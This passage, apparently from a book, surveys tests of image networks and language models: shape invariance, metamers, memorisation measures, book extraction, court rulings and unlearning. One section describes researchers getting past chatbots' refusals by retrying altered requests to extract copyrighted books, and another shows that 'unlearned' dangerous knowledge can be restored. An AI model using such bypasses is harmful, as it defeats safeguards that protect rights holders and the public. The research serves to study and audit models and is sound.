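They also retrained the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained to rely on shape more than texture. It classified nearly every test figure as a circle, including a rhombus, and gave "square" the higher probability only for real squares, a rectangle and a right-angled triangle. A network can therefore favour shape over texture without registering the shape as a whole. The rectangle result is weak evidence about selectivity, because the network could answer only "square" or "circle".

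### Same and different

Same-different tests seem well suited to finding out whether a network registers relations, because no stretch of edge, however long, shows whether two objects are the same. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained convolutional networks on 23 visual puzzles. The networks easily learned the puzzles about spatial arrangement, such as whether one figure was inside another, but had much more trouble judging whether two figures were identical. In a simpler version of the task, learning became harder as the picture got larger and the items could be arranged in more ways. A network that received the two items through separate channels learned easily, so the difficulty lay in picking out the items rather than comparing them.

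Those networks had started from random weights. *Five Points to Check When Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) started with a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. After further training, the network solved the same puzzles with more than 90% accuracy. The earlier failures therefore depended on the networks' training and design, and did not reveal a limit of all convolutional networks.

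The test pictures in these experiments were of the same kind as the training pictures. In *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Support Relational Reasoning in the Same-Different Task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) trained ResNets to judge whether two irregular outlines were the same or different, then tested them on pairs drawn in other ways, such as filled shapes or arrows. Accuracy fell substantially, although the same-different relation had not changed. More varied training did not solve the problem, whereas after training with 256 pictures, pigeons had transferred fully to new ones. Puebla and Bowers concluded that current convolutional networks could not learn the relation.

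Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found networks that could learn to judge whether two objects were the same or different. Their best results came from a transformer, a type of network that can relate any part of a picture directly to any other part. It had already learned to match a huge collection of internet pictures with their captions. After further training on pairs of plain squiggles, it judged pairs of coloured shapes and pairs of object photographs with nearly perfect accuracy. Training on squiggles transferred better than training on colourful pictures, probably because colour and texture offered other cues to learn.

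This meets the standard that Wright and Katz set for their monkeys and pigeons, which was equal performance on old and new items. However, two items counted as the same only if one was an exact copy of the other in a different place. So a network could pass by matching patches of the picture exactly, and might not treat two views of one object as the same.

### Pictures that only a network confuses

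The broken squares and circles are examples of too much invariance, because the network's answer stays the same when it should change. Baker and colleagues had to guess which changes to try, but Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) found a way to construct them in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They used networks that can run backwards, so that every picture corresponds to one complete set of internal values. They took the values that determine the class from one picture and the rest from another, and ran the network backwards. The new picture looked to people like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same class scores as the first. They could do this with almost any picture.

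Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, developed a test for ordinary networks. It borrows the term *metamer* from the study of colour, where it means lights that differ physically but look alike. The procedure has four steps:

1. Show the network a natural picture and record the activity in one of its layers.
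2. Start with random noise and adjust its pixels until it produces nearly the same activity in that layer.
3. Check that the network gives the new picture the same class as the original.
4. Ask people what the new picture shows.

When Feather and colleagues made pictures to match the activity in a network's late layers, people often could not recognise anything in them. Networks for speech and other sounds showed the same effect. Other networks also tended to fail on the pictures that people could not recognise, so much of the invariance was specific to the one network rather than required by the task. Two networks can therefore agree on nearly every photograph in a test and still differ greatly in what they treat as equivalent.

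Klüver's two lists contained only stimuli that he or a colleague had thought of trying. These methods search automatically for stimuli that belong on the equivalent list, but they need access to the network's weights. Nobody can produce the corresponding list for a monkey, so animals may also have strange metamers that no experimenter has found.

### Choosing pictures on which models disagree

Psychologists and neuroscientists also use image networks as models of human vision, and want to know which of several rival models responds most like a person. Ordinary pictures often can't settle this, because all the models classify them correctly. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) therefore made pictures that the models classify differently. A program adjusts the pixels until, for example, one network classifies the picture as a 3 with high confidence and another classifies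 it as a 7 with equally high confidence. At most one of these classifications can match that of a person who sees a single digit.

They did this for every pair in a set of networks that recognise handwritten digits, and again for networks trained on CIFAR-10. People then rated how clearly each class was present in the pictures. Networks that model what the pictures in each class look like predicted these ratings best. Networks that had learned only to assign labels did worse, and no network fully accounted for the ratings. The method separates large networks as the rectangle separates the corner rule from the four-sides rule in the grid example, and it too can separate only the candidates that somebody has included.

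Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often a comparison with ordinary pictures picks the wrong model. They used a collection of about 4.5 million human judgements, in which people saw photographs of three objects and chose the odd one out. A network can make the same choice if each photograph has a vector, taken from the network's last internal layer, and the similarity of two photographs is the product of their vectors. If S<sub>bc</sub> is the similarity of photographs b and c, the model chooses a with probability

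e<sup>S<sub>bc</sub>/T</sup> / (e<sup>S<sub>ab</sub>/T</sup> + e<sup>S<sub>ac</sub>/T</sup> + e<sup>S<sub>bc</sub>/T</sup>)

where T controls how random the choices are. If b and c have a similarity of 2, the other two pairs have a similarity of 1 and T is 1, the model picks a 58% of the time.

Researchers usually let each network adjust to the human data first, by finding the linear transformation of its vectors that predicts the judgements best. After this adjustment, several quite different networks predicted people almost as well as other people did, and no network was significantly better than all the rest. To find out what such a contest is worth, Avitan and Golan ran it with a known winner:

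1. Adjust 20 networks to the human judgements.
2. Choose one of them and let it produce artificial judgements, with as much randomness as people show.
3. Fit all 20 original networks to these artificial judgements, starting again from scratch.
4. Check whether the network that produced the judgements predicts new ones best.

Guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time. With around 100,000 judgements, a large experiment by psychologists' standards, the procedure identified it less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million judgements, it was right less than 80% of the time. The errors were also systematic, as the procedure chose one network especially often for data that other networks had produced. With ten more candidate networks, accuracy levelled off near 70%.

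The adjustment caused most of the problem. Restricting it made the right network easier to identify, but all the networks then predicted people's responses less accurately. A researcher who cares only about accurate prediction will therefore choose the method that is worst at telling the models apart. Avitan and Golan point out a further problem with comparing models on data from real people, which is that the true model is not among the candidates. They recommend using pictures designed to make the models' predictions differ.

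### Whether the test conditions were fair

Failures can also mislead. Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that many supposed differences between people and machines come from unequal test conditions. People and networks differ in how they take in images, which answers they can give and how they interpret the task. Firestone recommended placing the same limits on both where possible, and otherwise adapting the task to each, as psychologists do when they compare species.

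One of his examples is abstract patterns that networks label with great confidence, such as a few red, stitch-like lines that a network labels a baseball. People say they see only a pattern, but the network must choose one of its 1,000 labels and cannot answer "a pattern that looks a little like a baseball", so the different answers may not mean that networks see very differently. In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone limited people's choices too, showing them the patterns with two labels, the network's own and another, and asking which one a machine would choose. Nearly all the participants picked the network's label more often than chance.

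Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us about Human Vision?* (2020) that the agreement was much weaker than it looked. It varied greatly between patterns and fell when the alternative labels were more plausible. Together, the two experiments suggest that only some patterns contain features that people also associate with the label. Firestone's general point still holds, because comparing the network's forced choice with people's free descriptions could not have revealed this.

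Unequal conditions can also favour the machine. In *SPHINX* (2025), a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5 counted the shapes within larger figures correctly 76% of the time, compared with 55.2% for people. The people looked at a screen and had to keep the intermediate totals in their heads, while GPT-5 wrote out its counting step by step. When GPT-5 was wrong, it had often misread the figure and then reasoned correctly from the misreading. For example, it found five rows where there were four. People might well have scored higher than GPT-5 if they had been given pencil and paper.

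### Vision-language models and simple shapes

GPT-5 is a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text and answers in words. A tester can ask such a model what it sees, whereas Baker and colleagues had to retrain their networks to choose between two answers. In *Forgotten Polygons*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models to name regular polygons and count their sides. The table gives the share of correct names, then the share of correct counts, for two OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced.

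| Model | Triangle | Square | Pentagon | Hexagon | Heptagon | Octagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100%, 98% | 98%, 99% | 87%, 85% | 100%, 95% | 0.1%, 10% | 69%, 78% |
| GPT-4o | 99%, 100% | 97%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 68%, 78% | 92%, 58% | 49%, 71% |

Whether GPT-4o has the category "heptagon" depends on whether the test is naming the shape or counting its sides. For at least 34% of the heptagons, it gave the right name and the wrong number of sides. The language models behind all 13 systems correctly stated how many sides a heptagon has when asked without a picture, so GPT-4o's errors did not come from lacking that fact. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the models recognise familiar shapes from memory and do not count their sides. But GPT-4o was better at counting the sides of hexagons and octagons than at naming the shapes, which this explanation does not predict.

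The models did worst with irregular and invented figures. On one such task, GPT-4o counted the sides correctly only 7% of the time. When Rudman and colleagues marked the figure with letters or numbers and told the model to go through them, accuracy rose to 93%. That might mean GPT-4o could already count sides but needed help keeping track of them. But the marks may have introduced a shortcut, because if the corners are numbered 1 to 7, a model can get the answer by reading the largest number.

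In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models recognise a picture after it has been rotated. They showed the models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. In half the pairs it could, and in the rest the second picture showed something else.

| Pictures | GPT-5.2, "yes" to rotated copies | GPT-5.2, "no" to other pictures | Gemini 2.5 Pro, "yes" to rotated copies | Gemini 2.5 Pro, "no" to other pictures |
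|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Sketches of objects | 85% | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| Handwritten characters from 50 scripts | 70% | 81% | 55% | 99% |
| Printed English letters | 53% | 95% | 79% | 100% |
| Handwritten English letters | 39% | 97% | 37% | 100% |

The two columns for each model measure invariance and selectivity separately, and they need to be read together because one smaller model answered "no" to nearly everything, which gave it perfect selectivity but an overall score of 50%. Qiu and colleagues argue that the models depend on familiar content, since they do best with photographs of known objects. But GPT-5.2 recognised fewer rotated copies of English letters, printed or handwritten, than of characters from 50 scripts, many of them far less familiar. The comparison between photographs and characters is also uneven, because the photographs were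 rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the characters by 10 to 90 degrees.

Some tests require models to do more than recognise one shape at a time. *JigShape* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on jigsaw puzzles with interlocking pieces. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat chance on four-by-four puzzles, scoring 70%, and its score fell almost to chance on eight-by-eight puzzles. Models with special training scored over 97% on the small puzzles but less than 5% on twelve-by-twelve puzzles. The training had taught them to solve puzzles of one size but had not given them a method that works for every size.

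*Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, counted all the shapes in a crowded scene correctly 96.5% of the time, but counted the shapes of a target class correctly in only 72.0% of scenes. When shown a single cropped shape, it judged correctly whether the shape belonged to the target class 95.9% of the time. These percentages are not enough to establish the paper's conclusion that most of the counting errors do not come from missing or misreading individual shapes. A model that misjudges each shape independently 4.1% of the time would judge every shape correctly in about 72% of scenes with eight shapes and 43% of scenes with twenty. Some errors would cancel out in the count, and a model may also see a cropped shape more clearly than one in a crowd, so settling the question would require a record of how the model classified each shape in the scene.

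Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, showed 50 crowded scenes with shapes of five classes to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. They asked the models to list every shape with its position and to give the number in each class. In one scene with 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed all 173 with the right class, each within 20 pixels of its true position, but its class counts in the same response added up to 188.

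GPT-6.1 produced a perfect list for 20 of the 50 scenes but stated wrong numbers in 19 of them. Sonnet 5.5 produced a perfect list for 39 scenes and stated wrong numbers in all 39. When Shi and colleagues used a simple program to count the list entries instead of relying on the stated numbers, counting errors fell by 71% to 84%. A tester who had asked only for the numbers would have concluded that the models could not tell the shapes apart or find them all. The lists also needed some interpretation. Sonnet 5.5 used the word "diamond" for squares, and none of its 39 lists counted as perfect until Shi and colleagues accepted the word as the same class.

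## Tests of what language models have memorised, 2019 to 2026

Training rewards a language model for predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A model can do this well by storing passages of its training text, just as image networks could fit random labels by storing them. Researchers call this *memorisation*. It matters to people whose private messages or copyrighted books were in the training data. There are several tests for it, and the same text can count as memorised under one test but not under another.

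### Five tests of one sentence

Suppose one document in an imaginary model's training data repeats the sentence "The locker code at Tarn Hall is 4071" several times. Somebody chose the code at random from the 10,000 possible four-digit codes. Each word and each digit is one token, so the sentence has eleven tokens.

When the trained model receives the seven words before the code, it gives the correct first digit, 4, a probability of 4%. The most likely first digit is 1. But after a 4, the model gives each remaining correct digit a probability of about 79%. The whole code therefore has a probability of 0.04 × 0.79³, or about 2%, which makes it the second most likely code after 1234, at 5%.

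Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure called *exposure*. The tester plants a random sequence, known as a canary, in the training data. After training, the tester ranks it by probability among all the sequences that could have been planted instead:

exposure = log<sub>2</sub>(number of possible sequences) − log<sub>2</sub>(rank)

The code 4071 ranks second out of 10,000, so its exposure is 13.3 − 1 = 12.3, close to the maximum of 13.3. If the model had never seen the sentence, a randomly chosen code would have a 2 in 10,000 chance of ranking first or second.

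Verbatim continuation is a simpler test. The tester gives the model the start of a training text, takes the most likely token at every step, and checks whether the result matches the rest of the text. The imaginary model fails this test because it continues with 1234.

Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore counts a text as extractable if *n* attempts have at least a probability *p* of producing it exactly. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, all *n* fail with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. As *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows, the tester then needs

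*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

With a 2% chance per attempt, 114 attempts give a 90% chance of seeing the code. Guessing codes at random would take 23,025.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) counts a text as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model output all of it. A program searches for the shortest such prompt, which may be gibberish. If the shortest prompt it finds for the 11-token locker sentence has 13 tokens, the compression ratio is 11/13, or 0.85, and the sentence fails the test because the ratio must exceed 1. A prompt containing the whole sentence would also fail, because it would be at least as long as the sentence. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because the search may have missed a shorter prompt.

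Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compare models trained with and without a document *x*:

mem(*x*) = average score on *x* of models trained with *x* − average score on *x* of models trained without *x*

The score is the share of tokens a model predicts correctly when given the true preceding tokens. The locker sentence has ten tokens to predict after the first. If models trained with the document get seven right on average and models trained without it get three, the sentence's counterfactual memorisation is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

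| Test | Result for the locker sentence | Memorised? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12.3 out of a possible 13.3 | Yes |
| Verbatim continuation | 1234 | No |
| Repeated sampling | 90% chance within 114 attempts | Depends on the number of attempts allowed |
| Compression | Ratio of 0.85 | No |
| Counterfactual | Difference of 0.4 | Yes, to a moderate degree |

Exposure and continuation also gave different results in a real experiment. Carlini and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 weights on 5 megabytes of financial news, to which they added "The random number is 281265017". The number ranked first out of a billion possible numbers, an exposure of about 30. It was about 15 times as likely as the second-ranked number, which differed by one digit. But the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a tester who took the most likely digit at each step would have missed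 the number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure because it can detect slight increases in a code's probability when the generated responses show no sign of the code.

Exposure is easy to misread. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, the Google program that suggests how to finish sentences in emails. A canary planted 10,000 times among a billion training sequences reached an exposure of only 10. Exposure depends only on rank, so a value of 10 means that about one possible phrase in 1,024 was at least as likely as the canary. It does not show how much more likely the canary was than the other phrases, although they describe it as 1,000 times more likely than another random phrase.

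### Telling memory from a good guess

A model that continues "1, 2, 3, 4" with "5, 6, 7, 8" may have stored that sequence or worked out the rule. The model probably has stored "To be, or not to be", but from thousands of sources, so a correct continuation of the quotation doesn't show whether it memorised any particular one.

*Quantifying Memorization across Neural Language Models* (2022), led by Nicholas Carlini, compared two models of similar size on passages from a text collection called the Pile. The sample included many repeated passages. GPT-Neo, which had trained on the Pile, continued about 40% of the passages correctly. GPT-2, which had not, continued about 6% correctly, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Without GPT-2's score, a tester might have counted all of GPT-Neo's correct continuations as memory of the Pile.

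The control in a memorisation test is either a model that has not seen the text or a set of unseen texts made in the same way. Carlini and colleagues point out that any good model of English should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. A random code is useful in these tests because it cannot be predicted from a rule and is unlikely to appear in any other document.

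Zhang and colleagues applied the control to ordinary documents. Their measure is a version of the criterion based on history, because it compares models with different training histories on the same input. They trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not. In a collection of news articles, a press release in capital letters scored 0.65, a soup recipe 0.58, and a report about a suspended student 0.28. Two automated notices about stock options scored only 0.04, because models that were not trained on one notice were trained on others that differed only in the company and the numbers.

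A widely copied song lyric would also score near zero, even though the model might recite every word, because removing one copy leaves all the others. The score can also be low because a text is so irregular that even the models trained on it predict it badly. Because the score is an average over many models, it describes a training procedure better than it describes any single model. Zhang and colleagues could train 400 models because each had only about 112 million weights, but nobody could train that many models the size of a leading chatbot.

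### Membership tests and the date shortcut

A *membership test* uses a model's outputs to infer whether a text was in its training data, even if the model cannot reproduce the text. The simplest version classifies a text as training data if the model gives it a high enough probability. But a model may also give a high probability to a cliché that was not in its training data, so other versions compare the probability with a second model's, or use only the probabilities of the text's least likely words.

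*A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) explains how exposure can also serve as a membership test. If a tester labels every canary with an exposure of at least 10 as "seen", about one in 1,024 unseen canaries will be wrongly labelled.

A test on ordinary text needs some examples that were in the model's training data and some that were not. In 2023 Weijia Shi and colleagues collected both from Wikipedia. The articles in the training data dated from before 2017, and the others were about events in 2023, after the models were trained. Several membership tests did clearly better than chance on this collection, but a reader could also sort many of the articles by looking for a recent date.

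In 2024 Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr checked this by building classifiers that used only the texts, without the language model. These classifiers beat the published membership tests on Shi's collection and on several others, where the seen and unseen texts differed in date, wording or format. The tank story has the same problem, with weather in place of dates, but lacks such a control. A good score on such a collection is therefore no evidence that a test has detected anything about the model.

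Dividing one collection at random before training ensures that the texts used for training and those held out differ only by chance. Michael Duan and colleagues used texts divided this way in 2024 and found that membership tests, which try to tell whether a text was in the training data, barely beat guessing in most cases. They attributed this to the models being trained on a huge amount of text only once or a few times, and to many held-out texts sharing phrases with the training texts.

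In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues tried a test that needed much more computation, training many comparison models with and without the texts in question. Under realistic conditions, the test still ranked the seen text above the unseen one in fewer than 70% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Most texts affect a model only slightly, so a membership test's failure to detect a text is weak evidence that the text was not in the training data.

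### How much a model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can memorise in total by training it on random sequences of tokens. These have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing something about them. Suppose one sequence takes 704 bits to write down. If a compression program using the trained model's probabilities could write it in 100 bits, the model has stored the other 604. The researchers added up these savings over all the sequences and increased the amount of data until the total stopped rising.

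"How much do language models memorize?" (2025) reports a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight, based on training hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights. Other estimates are lower, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What the model had to store | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | About 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, as reported in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) | Invented facts | About 2 |
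| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) | Random token sequences, in a small set of weights added to a finished model | At least 2.0 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) | Random labels | About 0.8 |

The experiment with added weights also shows why the choice of what to subtract matters. In one run, training reduced the average code length of random sequences that the model had never seen from 1,068 bits to about 840. The added weights had learned what random text is like in general, but had not brought any training sequence below 704 bits. The run therefore counted as no memorisation, although the model's predictions had improved a great deal. The paper describes its estimates as lower bounds, partly because this method ignores sequences that the weights have learned incompletely.

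A capacity limit can rule out the claim that a model has stored all its training data, but not the claim that it has stored a particular text. If the limit of 3.6 bits per weight also holds for larger models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, can store about 252 billion bits. Meta trained it on some 15 trillion tokens, so it has room for about one bit per 60 tokens. But a novel of 100,000 tokens might take 300,000 bits at three bits per token, which is about one part in 840,000 of the model's capacity.

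### Extracting whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Because the models' weights were public, the researchers could calculate the probability of each continuation directly instead of sampling thousands of times. Most of the models had not memorised even parts of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised several almost completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Starting from only that book's opening words and always taking the most likely next token, the model produced nearly the entire book.

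An early version of the study, from 2025, used a finer measure. The experimenters gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. For Llama 3.1 70B, this probability was over one half for about 42% of the Harry Potter book. To reach one half over 50 tokens, a model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 98.6%. Knowledge of the author's style alone could not produce such certainty over long stretches of a novel.

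Companies don't publish the weights of most commercial models, and their chatbots may refuse to recite books. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported a way to test these models anyway. They gave a model the beginning of a book and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more. If it refused, they tried many slightly altered versions of the request until one worked.

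| Model | Did the test need altered requests? | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered nearly word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

The runs used different settings, so these results do not rank the models by how much they had memorised. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its 4% reflects that refusal more than what its weights had stored. The high figures are much stronger evidence of memorisation, because the requests did not contain the missing text.

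### How two courts judged storage

In November 2025, a German court and an English court considered whether an AI model contains a copy of its training data. In the German case, GEMA, a society that manages songwriters' rights, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. LG München I's judgment of 11 November, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics.

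GEMA's lawyers had used short requests, such as "What are the lyrics of" followed by a title, and the models had returned recognisable versions of the songs. Nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. The chatbot had not searched the web, and the requests did not contain the lyrics. The court ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex, which left the models' weights as the source.

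OpenAI objected that users can provoke such outputs, and demonstrated this by giving the chatbot a riddle made of thirteen small tasks. Each task had a one-word answer, and together the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court replied that this was nothing like asking for a song by its title. The compression test also separates the two cases, because the riddle was more than ten times as long as the text it produced.

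The court soundly inferred from the outputs that the models had stored the lyrics. But it defined memorisation as a complete transfer of the training data into the weights, which the outputs did not establish, because the lyrics came out with changes. The outputs do support the court's narrower finding that the models could reproduce the songs recognisably. The court also held that nobody had to locate the lyrics in the weights or explain how they were stored, and it compared the model to an MP3 file, which keeps a recording in a compressed and altered form.

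A week earlier, the High Court of Justice in England had reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Getty, a picture agency, had sued the company behind Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. The judge held that the model's weights were not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because they had never contained or stored such a copy.

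Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs, not because its weights stored them. The experts on both sides agreed that the model can produce images nearly identical to some of its training images. But nobody presented evidence that it had memorised any of the works in question, so the court did not have to decide what such evidence would prove.

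One expert pointed out that the weights took up 3.44 gigabytes, while one training dataset was about 220 terabytes, some 64,000 times as large. As with books, the weights could not have stored the whole dataset but could still have stored some of it. A thousand images compressed to 10 kilobytes each would fill only 0.3% of the file. The two judgments therefore disagree less about the facts than their outcomes suggest.

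Both cases went to appeal. The German one is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to the tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Tobitt (2025) reported in December that Getty had permission to appeal, and the law firm Pinsent Masons wrote in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case (*Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). According to another firm, Burges Salmon, a key question is whether a model must store an actual copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. Answering that legal question would not show whether Stable Diffusion has memorised any particular photograph.

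In July 2026 the Munich court ruled against Suno, whose model generates music, in another case brought by GEMA. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court again found that a model had memorised its training data, because people could get the original songs back out of it. The magazine says this directly contradicts the Getty ruling, but Getty had offered no comparable evidence.

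### Savings after apparent forgetting

A model that cannot produce a text may still retain something of it. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus dealt with the same problem in human memory in a book of 1885. He learned lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then measured how long it took to learn them again. If L is the time the first learning took and R the time for relearning, then

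savings = (L − R) / L

If a list takes 20 minutes to learn and 12 minutes to relearn, the savings are 40%. Ebbinghaus found savings of about 58% after 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after a month. A person who can't recite a list may therefore still relearn it faster than a new one. The comparison with a new list matters because practice at learning lists could also make relearning faster.

Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg applied this measure to neural networks in 1989. Other researchers had found that after a network learned a second set of problems, it often got the first set wrong. Hetherington and Seidenberg showed that such a network could relearn the first set quickly, so it had forgotten less than its wrong answers suggested.

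Developers sometimes train a language model to forget private, copyrighted or dangerous material, a process called *unlearning*. They often check the result by asking about the material, but a refusal or a wrong answer shows only that the output has changed. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* shows that merely instructing a model not to give famous quotations stopped it from completing them, but short prompts could still draw many of them out.

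Applied to the locker code, a savings test would work as follows:

1. Train the model to forget the sentence until it no longer gives the code.
2. Train it on the sentence again and count the steps until it gives the code reliably.
3. Do the same with an otherwise similar model that has never seen the sentence.

If the first model takes 5 steps and the second takes 40, the savings are 35/40, or 88%. Without the second model for comparison, the quick relearning might only mean that a single short sentence is easy to learn.

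Some studies of unlearning use a variant of this test, giving the model a fixed amount of new training and measuring how much of the old material returns. In 2024 Shengyuan Hu and colleagues took a model that had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter books and trained it on general information about the series. It again produced passages from the books word for word. That same year, Jakub Łucki and colleagues found that training on ten unrelated examples could restore most of the dangerous knowledge that an unlearning method had appeared to remove. The new training cannot have taught the models what they then produced, so the material must have survived in the weights.

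In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger also designed a stricter test. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, then retrained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. They chose independent facts, so that knowing some would not help in guessing the others. When the facts came from the model's original training, accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. They concluded that most current methods hide information more than they remove it.

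In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data before training models with 6.9 billion weights, so the models learned little of the material to begin with. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models treated with earlier safeguards. The savings measure predicts this result if there is little old knowledge to revive.

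However, a model may relearn slowly even if it still holds the information, because some unlearning methods deliberately make models hard to retrain. A tester can check for this by also teaching the model comparable material that it has never seen. If the model learns the new material just as slowly, the method may have hampered learning in general, and the slow relearning is no longer good evidence of forgetting.

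## Tests of whether language models have a concept, 2020 to 2026

A language model can store the definition of a square and repeat it on request. People who say that a model understands squares usually mean that it can also apply the definition to cases it has never seen. To test this, experimenters applied the methods of the shape experiments to text. They change a part of a question that should affect the answer, or one that should not, and compare the model's answers.

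### Changing the names, the order and the numbers

Suppose a model's training data included this problem: "Mia buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5. How many does she have now?" The model might reach the correct answer, 31, by working it out, by recalling the stored number, or by multiplying the first two numbers in the text and subtracting any others.

| Change to the problem | Right answer | Stored answer | Multiply, then subtract |
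|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Omar instead of Mia | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| "Mia gives away 5 pencils from the 3 boxes of 12 she bought" | 31 | 31 | 3 |
| 4 boxes of 15, gives away 7 | 53 | 31 | 53 |
| An added remark that 6 of the pencils are short | 31 | 31 | 25 |
| "Is given 5" instead of "gives away 5" | 41 | 31 | 31 |

Changing the name exposes neither fault. Changing the numbers shows whether the model has stored the answer, but not whether it uses the crude formula. That formula fails when the order changes or an irrelevant number is added. The last row and the original form a *minimal pair*, two texts that differ only in the property tested. The last row measures selectivity because the answer should change.

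In 2020 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues turned such changes into a checklist. Cherep and colleagues report that Ribeiro's team argued that overall accuracy can hide systematic failures of particular abilities. Some of the team's tests checked a single ability in simple cases, such as understanding "not". Others made a change that should not affect the answer, such as naming a different city in a customer's review. A third kind made a change that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding a complaint to a review should not raise the rating a program gives it. In the same year Alex Warstadt and colleagues published a large collection of minimal pairs for grammar. A model passes if it gives "The keys to the cabinet are here" a higher probability than "The keys to the cabinet is here".

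Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested language models on school mathematics in 2024. They turned 100 problems into templates and filled each with new names and numbers. The models' scores varied between versions of the same problems, and tended to fall when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark that sounded relevant, such as that some of the fruit was smaller than average, reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

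The leading models of 2026 cope well with at least one demanding change of this kind, a new meaning for a familiar term. For example, if a prompt redefines π as 462, the first digit of π is 4. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of 1,244 such items, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed it on 63.0%. Without the redefinition, GPT-6 Astra used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so its high score did not come from always preferring the odd answer.

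Language models still have trouble with longer logic problems. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested eight leading models on computer-generated problems in which the model had to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Beyond a depth of ten, accuracy fell towards chance, and the models increasingly answered that the statement could not be proved. The paper concludes that the models have not learned a robust general method of working back from a statement to the facts.

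The decline in accuracy alone does not establish that conclusion. A system that has the right method but makes an error on 2% of steps will complete 82% of ten-step proofs and only 36% of fifty-step ones. It will also tend to answer "unprovable", because overlooking one fact is enough to break a proof. The models' explanations often listed facts as missing when they were present, which would fit either account.

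### Why a short exam works for people

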